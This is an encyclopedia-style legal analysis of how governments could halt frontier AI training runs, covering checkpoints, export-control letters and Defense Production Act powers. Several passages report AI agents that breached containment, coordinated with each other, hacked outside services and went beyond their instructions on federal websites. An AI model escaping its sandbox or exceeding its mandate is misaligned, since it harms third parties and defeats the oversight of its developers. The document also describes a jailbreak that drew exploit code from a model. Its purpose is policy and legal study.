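# Domestic legal authority to stop a frontier AI training run

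## What a government has to order to stop a training run

Domestic legal authority to stop a frontier AI training run is the power of a government to order a company to stop training a frontier model. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time, and a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most law on AI deals with products, meaning systems that somebody sells or services that the public uses. Training happens before there is a product, inside one company and the data centres it uses, and it is unclear which laws apply to it.

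The question became practical in 2026. OpenAI twice paused the training of its most capable models after its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) reached the internet from environments built to contain them. No government ordered either pause. In June the US Commerce Department had used an export-control letter to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic had already released both.

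### Training runs and checkpoints

A training run is the period of computation, often weeks or months, in which a developer sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan for combining them, make up the working model. During the run, thousands of specialised chips repeat one cycle. The model processes a batch of data, and the training software measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

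In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of data that is mostly text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or tracking down a fact, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned high scores. The model may run code and call software tools during this stage, so it can harm people outside the company before any of them has access to it.

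Chips fail regularly in a run of this size, so developers save checkpoints to limit how much work they lose. A checkpoint contains the weights, the run's place in the data, the current settings, and the running averages that the software uses to size its next adjustment to the weights. An engineer stops a run by ending the job on the cluster of chips, and the developer loses only the computation done since the last checkpoint. An engineer can resume the run by loading the checkpoint onto enough suitable chips. These can be different chips, even in another country, though moving a large run takes engineering work.

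A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop a training run or keep it stopped. It has to forbid the developer to resume from a saved checkpoint at any site, because otherwise the developer could stop the run in one data centre and continue it in another. The checkpoint is also a working model, and late in a run it may be nearly as capable as the finished one. An order could therefore require the developer to secure the checkpoint or delete it. Deletion is much harsher, since it destroys months of work that stopping the run would leave intact.

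### Direct and indirect halts

A developer usually relies on other companies to train a model. A cloud or data-centre operator provides the building, cooling and network, and often owns the chips. Other companies supply the chips and the electricity. One company may fill several of these roles, as Google does when it trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designed.

A direct halt is an order to the developer to stop training. It can cover a single run and leave the company's other work alone, but the authority has to know that the run exists and rely on the developer to comply. An indirect halt stops training by removing something it needs, such as chips, electricity, staff or a data-centre licence. A ban on chip deliveries does little to a run whose chips are already in place, though it may prevent the next one. Cutting the power stops a run at once, unless the site has its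 own generators, but it also stops every other customer's work in the building. A cloud operator can lock an account or end a job, but it may not know which of a customer's jobs is the training run, and a developer with a checkpoint stored elsewhere can try to resume the run with another operator.

### Training, internal use and public access

Stopping a training run leaves every existing copy of the model usable. Employees can keep using the latest checkpoint, and customers can keep using whatever the company has already released. Internal use can be stopped separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after a limited internal trial revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI later redeployed the model on a restricted basis, according to IT Brief New Zealand.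 Stopping public access is a third step, and it is the one that most existing legal powers address.

A law that lets a government do one of three things, stop training, withdraw a model from the market or suspend a service, may not let it do the others. Powers to withdraw a model or suspend a service don't apply to a model that has never been released. A ban on further training would not shut down a model that millions of people already use.

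Reinforcement learning makes training hard to separate from internal use, because the model has to run in order to learn. An order against running a model with tools would stop much reinforcement learning, even if its drafters meant to cover only staff use. An order against changing the weights would still let the developer test the same model, with the same tools and the same chance of escape. This gap matters because the incident behind OpenAI's first pause happened in a test, not in a training run.

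### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

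OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company first restricted internal use of its models. OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own safety rules.

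During the pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. Its announcement mentions no pause in pre-training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The announcement had called the large run "planned", whereas the later post describes it as restarted after a pause, so it is not quite clear whether OpenAI interrupted the run or delayed its start. A halt order would need to cover both cases.

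On 20 September an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, so the September pause went further, stopping training and much internal use together. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the decision with different incidents, in which OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The company had disclosed those incidents on 25 September, a few hours before the news of the pause.

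OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of eleven days, which fits a start on 20 September, when the agent escaped. If the wider pause began when OpenAI announced it on 25 September, it lasted about six days. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model from the run in which the agent escaped.

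Stopping the run took time even for the company that owned it. OpenAI's August rules expected its teams to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Business Standard reports that in September the run failed to stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A government would add its own delay, and it would also need a way to check whether training was still stopped. OpenAI announced the October restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks anyone who relied on its public statements would have believed that training was still on hold.

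At each step OpenAI decided what to stop, and it chose to start again only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. When it delayed Astra in August, a White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A voluntary pause also depends on a policy that the company can rewrite. Axios notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, and rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

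### Five tests for a power to halt

Reach, trigger, speed, duration and review decide what a legal power is worth against a run that may end within weeks.

Reach is whether the power covers training runs whose models have not been released. If the power applies only from release, the run will be over before the government can use the power to stop it.

The trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before an authority may act. If the law requires proof of harm or a completed investigation, the developer might finish training before the authority has that evidence.

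Speed is the time between the government's decision to stop the run and an order that binds the developer. A thirty-day notice period could last longer than the rest of the run.

Duration is how long the order stays in force. A checkpoint saves the run's progress, so an order that lapses after two weeks delays the developer by about two weeks and changes little else, unless somebody uses the time to fix the problem.

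The rules on review determine who can confirm, change or cancel the order. The training run may finish if a court suspends the order until judgment, but if the order stays in force, competitors may have built better models by the time the court rules.

### What existing AI laws allow an authority to stop

Perez searched forty AI governance instruments for any requirement to stop. They included national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, as well as technical standards and company safety policies. For each, he recorded whether it empowers a public authority to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the ability to halt. He also recorded what the halt applies to: a system in operation, a service or its use, a product's presence on the market, or the decision to develop or deploy a model.

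Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds.

| Instrument | What has to stop |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A high-risk system in operation; the market availability of a system or general-purpose model |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | A licensee's use of a system it has altered so that the system can no longer carry disclosures of AI origin |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | The output of illegal content; in serious cases, the service |
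| China, Measures on human-like interactive AI (2026) | The service, or functions of it |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system in operation, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A breach of safety duties, which may mean ceasing to provide the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A system involved in a serious incident |

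None of the seven targets training. The Chinese measures of 2023 even list further training as one way for a provider to correct a model that has produced illegal content. The Korean and Vietnamese laws place duties on developers, and a government lawyer might argue that a model using tools during reinforcement learning is already a system in operation. But that would stretch provisions that Perez reads as ways of stopping a running system. The undertakings to delay or withhold development in his survey are all voluntary. They appear in the safety frameworks of three AI developers and in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.

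The survey's author says that it does not cover every jurisdiction and is probably incomplete even by his own criterion. Its choice of instruments matters more here. It excludes general laws on exports, national emergencies or electricity supply because governing AI is not their core task, but the letter to Anthropic rested on such a law. The count of seven is therefore good evidence that AI-specific law offers almost nothing against a training run, but it is no evidence either way about older and broader powers.

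An authority can order a developer to halt a training run only if a constitution, a statute, or a rule made under either gives it the power to bind the developer. Without that power, the order is only a request, which the developer may refuse and a court will not enforce. A bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, gives no one that power unless it becomes law.

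A second body of evidence from Perez suggests that missing authority is a common reason why harmful AI keeps running. It covers 1,213 reported incidents, which two language models coded and he partly checked by hand. In 632 of them, stopping the system was conceivable, but nobody did because something necessary for doing so did not exist. He judges that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those 632. Agentic systems showed the opposite pattern, with the technical means missing in 30 of 35 cases. The division between legal and technical gaps is the least reliable part of the study because it has no measure of agreement between the two models. The incidents are also mostly deepfakes, biased decisions and similar harms from systems in use, so they provide little direct evidence about training runs. The result for agents does fit OpenAI's experience in September, when the authority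 to stop the run was never in doubt but the automatic stop failed.

International law does not yet provide a way to stop a training run. The only treaty among the three international instruments in the survey, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, contains no binding requirement to stop anything. No treaty defines a trigger for halting a run, and no international body has the task of determining that a trigger states agreed on beforehand has been met. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the automation of AI development. Until states create that capacity, a government that wants to stop a run has to find both the power and the trigger in its own law.

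## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take its two most capable models offline within hours. This is the closest a government is known to have come to halting a frontier developer's work by binding order. The letter restricted who could receive finished models and did not mention training. But it rested on export-control law, which can apply to unreleased software and technical information, so a similar letter might interfere with a training run.

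### From the release to the return of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

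The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement was to last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes from a copy seen by Bloomberg. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day.

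Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, and Anthropic remained free to serve American citizens and permanent residents. But the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time and, according to Mondaq, had 90 minutes to comply, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that organisations listed in an annex could now receive Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). It did not cover Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on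 1 July.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had found a method that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used the export control as a last resort. He said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

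Lutnick gave no such explanation in his letter. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, which tests AI models.

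Anthropic first disputed the facts, saying it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models and the tasks, whereas the government published no technical findings with the letter.

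Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that withdrew a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. Others doubted the government's motive. Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities.

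The two sides settled the matter through safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's own list of these includes earlier government access to future models and dedicated computing power for government testing. In effect, Commerce used its control over foreign access to negotiate how the company protects its models.

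### The statute and the regulation

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, it has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The Commerce Department applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify the exports that need a licence.

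In an "is-informed" letter, the bureau notifies a single company, in writing and usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a named export. The requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a precursor to a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Nvidia received letters of this kind as recently as 2025. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was the first used to control access to an AI model.

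He relied on two provisions. One is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, which seems to be exactly what the letter did. But the text in the U.S. Code covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires an interagency process that includes public notice and comment. Together, these clauses let the secretary act before writing a permanent regulation, but only after the government has identified the technology. Commerce could reply that an interim power is of little use if officials must consult the public first. That is a fair practical point, but accepting it would give the identification requirement little effect.

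Section 4817 also bars the secretary from controlling material that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects, including "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the export regulations lack this limit, but § 4817 applies it to any control made under that section. It is an open question whether a model or its outputs count as informational materials.

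The other provision is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on foreign military intelligence. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for any item under the regulations when there is "an unacceptable risk" of diversion to a military-intelligence end use or end user. The bureau does not have to show that any diversion has occurred. The rule lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as two country groups that include Iran and North Korea. An end user must be an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or a national guard. An end use must involve developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items for such an organisation.

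Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give a finding of risk some factual basis. However, the firm knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. Commerce might defend the breadth by arguing that a hostile intelligence service can open an account from Canada as easily as from its own country. But the provision refers to "specific exports", and it is hard to see how a requirement covering nearly everyone on earth fits that wording.

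### Deemed exports and the meaning of "release"

The regulations count two things as exports: sending something across a border, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. It is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that the rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents or to certain protected individuals, such as refugees.

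Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology or source code by exchanging it orally or in writing, or by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code. Handing a foreign engineer a file of model weights probably qualifies, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself.

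A customer of a hosted model receives only answers to prompts sent over the internet, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the developer's servers. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the definition of an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power, and it was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls.

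Commerce could argue that access lets a foreign rival copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* expressly excludes object code from its definition of deemed exports. Harvard Law Review raises the objection that Commerce would have to explain why the risk of copying matters for a chat window when the regulations disregard it for object code.

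Commerce's better argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. The regulations treat information necessary for developing or using a controlled item as technology. Software for carrying out cyberattacks may be a controlled item, so an answer that explains how to build it may be technology. Sending that answer to a foreign user is plainly a written exchange. Congress also stated in the Act that the government should regulate the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". That language would help Commerce answer the objection that a hosted model is only a service.

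This argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. It would justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but he required one for the models themselves and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help to build. To justify a ban on all foreign access on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. On the law as it stood in June, the case for treating ordinary access as an export is the weaker one.

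### Questions from Congress

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce, before acting, had asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could be restored. Another question was what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the requirement, since neither the statute nor § 744.22 contains any.

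In one question, the members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B) for that duty, although the notice-and-comment requirement is in subsection (a)(2). Kessler addressed part of the question at the July hearing. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required, because "is-informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

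Kessler's account of how the bureau handles these letters under § 744.22 may be correct, but it does not explain how a technology becomes "identified" under § 4817, which is a separate step from reviewing a licence. If Kessler is right about the procedure, the letter can probably rely only on the military-intelligence ground, where a worldwide ban is hardest to defend.

### A letter aimed at a training run

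The regulations do not require an item to have been released to market, so a checkpoint from an unfinished training run could be subject to them on the same basis as a released model's weights. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to all items in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere, including items on no control list. They exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, but a company that keeps its weights secret can hardly claim either exclusion.

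The regulations, though, control the movement of items and information between people and places, and changing a model's weights inside an American data centre involves no such movement. Commerce would have to stop the run indirectly, by cutting foreign staff off from it.

Suppose a developer in California has six weeks left in a training run. A hundred of its engineers and researchers work with the weights and training code: 60 US citizens, 12 permanent residents, 3 refugees and 25 people on temporary work visas. Commerce sends the developer an "is-informed" letter that names the unfinished model, its checkpoints and the code.

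The letter could forbid the company to release any of this to the 25 visa holders without a licence. Since people can release technology by talking or writing, the ban would keep the visa holders out of code reviews and technical meetings as well as the files. Giving one of them a password that opened a checkpoint would require a licence, just as handing over its contents would. The company could apply for licences, but the bureau reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The company could not wait for the restriction to lapse either, because the June letter was to stay in force until the bureau revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

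The other 75 could lawfully continue the training run. They could load checkpoints, replace failed chips, change the settings and keep adjusting the weights, because nothing they share among themselves is an export. The June letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but in the regulations that phrase means transfers within a single foreign country. The 75 could also take advice from the 25, because information that passes from a foreign colleague to an American is not a release to a foreign person, but they could not show the 25 the current code.

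Whether the run stopped would depend on who the 25 visa holders were. A large run mostly proceeds by itself until something breaks. If they included everybody who understood the networking software, the next serious fault might end the run, and a careful company might pause it before then. If their colleagues could cover for them, the run would continue, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic shut everything down to comply in June because it could not sort its customers by nationality in an evening. The company would not need to do the same, because an American employer already holds documents on each employee's right to work and could close 25 accounts the same day.

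Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, went further and suggested that such a rule might make frontier development illegal, because so many foreigners work on these models. That overstates the law, because a company with enough eligible staff could still lawfully develop a model without sharing it with foreigners. In practice, though, the rule might stop development at a laboratory that relies heavily on foreign researchers. The June episode offers little evidence either way. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two finished models for two weeks. The company trained its new classifier before the controls ended, but the classifier was not one of the controlled models.

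The developer's lawyers could argue that weights are like object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out, because only a computer can read them. If a court agreed, the developer could let foreign staff in the United States keep using the weights, though not the source code. Commerce could answer that it has treated weights as technology before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, controlled the export of certain model weights. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, so Commerce would be relying on a classification it had abandoned.

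Another obstacle is that section 744.22 is triggered by a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A government that feared a model might escape its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would have to present that fear as a risk of diversion. The wording would cover theft of the weights by a foreign state but not an accident inside an American data centre.

One part of the regulations restricts Americans' activities as well as their exports. A rule described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) requires US persons to obtain a licence for specific activities that support certain military-intelligence end uses and end users, even when the item involved is not subject to the regulations. This rule comes closest in export law to a direct halt, because it could in principle stop the 75 as well. But the activity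 must support a foreign military-intelligence service, and training a model for an American company's own use does not. Commerce would need evidence that the run served such a service.

### Training abroad and the supply of chips

Export controls have more force when an American company trains in another country. Sending code or weights to a data centre abroad is an ordinary export, whatever "release" means. A letter could require a licence for each further transmission, including software fixes and new checkpoints that engineers in the United States send to the site. Moving US-origin weights from there to a third country would be a reexport. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, releasing them abroad to an employee from a third country would be a deemed reexport.

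Even so, a run already under way has its code, data and latest weights on site. Local staff with existing access might keep it going as long as they needed nothing new from the United States. It is also less clear whether the regulations cover the new weights. They cover US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign products made with American technology, but Commerce would have to show that weights first computed abroad fall into one of those categories.

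The same controls could support a domestic power to halt training. If another law let the government stop a run in Texas, the developer might try to resume it in Norway from a saved checkpoint. The government could issue an "is-informed" letter on the same day as the halt, making it unlawful to send that checkpoint abroad without a licence.

Controls on chips have less effect on a run in progress. A separate section of the regulations, § 744.23, covers supercomputers and advanced chips, and a letter to a supplier could hold back chips bound for a foreign data centre. That would delay an expansion and might leave the site short of spares. The control does not apply to chips for a run inside the United States, because selling them to an American developer for domestic use is not an export.

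### Speed, and a theory no court has tested

Commerce sent a single letter three days after the release, without holding a hearing or publishing a rule, and Anthropic withdrew two models from use worldwide that night. An order against a training run could presumably bind a developer just as fast. But the models came down so quickly partly because Anthropic complied immediately and, according to Mondaq, chose to work with the government rather than go to court. A company that believed the order was unlawful might have kept serving customers and challenged Commerce to impose penalties, although few would risk criminal liability.

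Anthropic had the strongest interest of any developer in testing the theory that access to a hosted model is an export, but it did not sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, brought a case on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic complied and the government obtained new safeguards, but neither fact shows that the theory is correct, and neither bears on whether Commerce can forbid American staff to train models.

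According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau could restrict the spread of models from companies that stay out of the voluntary review process. President Trump set up that process by executive order in June. Commerce could use the same threat to influence training. A developer that stood to lose a quarter of its research team overnight might agree to pause a run that Commerce had no power to stop.

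## American emergency powers over industry and foreign transactions

Two American statutes give the president wider powers over business than export-control law does. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets him decide which orders companies fill first and, within limits, how they use their materials and facilities. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets him block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. No president has publicly used either law to stop an AI training run.

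*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., 2024), a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, ranks federal powers by their likely usefulness for tracking and licensing frontier AI. It puts the Defense Production Act (DPA) first but concludes that existing law could not support a complete licensing system. Halting a single training run is a smaller task, so a power too weak for licensing might still be enough.

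### The Defense Production Act's expiry date

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It let them lapse in October and November 2025, and they were due to expire again on 30 September 2026.

In early September President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended the government's defence production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The new expiry date is 11 December 2026, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The administration has kept using the Defense Production Act, and in October used it to help pay for a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production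 Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

As of 3 December, Congress had not passed another extension, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expected a new stopgap lasting into February or March. However, a spending law extends the Defense Production Act (DPA) only if it includes a clause doing so. A halt order issued under the Act in the first week of December might therefore lose its legal basis within days.

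Four sections of the Act have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They limit wage and price controls, protect companies that obey orders under the Act from liability, allow voluntary agreements between companies, and provide for review of foreign investments. None of them lets the president order an American company to stop its own work.

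A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031 but restrict the president's power to set priorities to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

### Priority orders and allocation

The compulsory powers of the Defense Production Act are in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511. The president can require a company to accept a defence contract and to perform it before any other. In practice, an agency rates its order DO or DX. Both take precedence over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders also take precedence over DO orders.

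A priority ("rated") order might interrupt training as a side effect. If the Pentagon placed one for most of a cloud operator's chips, the operator might have to take them from a customer's training run. A developer that trains on its own chips is better protected. It could argue that it doesn't rent out chips, and Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order for "a service not performed" unless the department directs otherwise.

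The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. A data centre is a facility and cloud computing is a service, so this power covers what a training run needs. Commerce's allocation rules go further than the statute's wording might suggest. An allocation order can make a company reserve capacity for defence work or cap the amount of a resource that goes to a given use. It can also be a directive, the closest thing in the DPA to a halt order, which can require a company to stop producing something or to switch its facilities to another purpose.

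The government has used its allocation power to prohibit activities before. In 1950 it banned the construction of bowling alleys, dance halls and other places of amusement to save building materials for defence. During the Korean War it also rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Bullock and colleagues write that no one has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the pandemic. Rozenshtein is right about at least the Trump administration, because in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency cited the power when it barred companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

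The Act allows the president to control "the general distribution of any material in the marketplace" only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service presents this finding as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires it only for controls on general distribution. Rationing AI chips across the country would require the finding, but taking over the chips at one data centre probably would not.

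### An allocation order against a training run

A halt under the DPA is easiest to justify when the government genuinely needs the computing power for defence. Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips in a Texas data centre while foreign hackers attack the power grid. The president allocates those chips for ninety days to federal agencies, which use existing models to search the utilities' software for weaknesses. The developer then has to save a checkpoint and stop training.

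The order would have to promote the "national defense", which the Act defines as a set of programmes that includes military and energy production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Defending the grid clearly qualifies. Under government guidance that Bullock and colleagues cite, cyberattacks can also justify using the priority and allocation powers.

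An allocation order would still be an awkward way to stop a training run. The developer could resume the run at another site unless the government allocated that capacity too. Commerce's rules reserve allocation for cases that priority orders cannot handle, and they call for sharing the burden fairly among suppliers, which makes it hard to single out one company. The agencies would also need a use for the chips, because if they took them and left them idle, the developer could argue that the government had not allocated anything.

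A government that fears the model itself doesn't need the chips, so it would have to argue that denying computing power to a dangerous run promotes the protection of critical infrastructure. That argument has some basis, because the Act lets the president attach conditions to an allocation, and the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July showed that a model can attack other companies' systems before its release.

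Allocating something usually means sharing it out among competing uses, and a government that only wants to stop a training run has no competing use for the computing power. Bullock and colleagues note that agencies used the priority power in the pandemic to stimulate production, not to prevent it. The building ban of 1950 shows that the government may forbid an activity outright under Title I of the Defense Production Act, but the ban was meant to free steel and other materials for defence, not to stop a dangerous activity. An allocation order is therefore defensible if the government needs the computing power, but weak if its only purpose is to stop the training.

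Bullock and colleagues describe two broader schemes. The government could allocate chips only to companies that meet its licensing conditions, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I. Either scheme would also work better against future runs than against a current one, because someone would first have to write the conditions and decide which companies met them.

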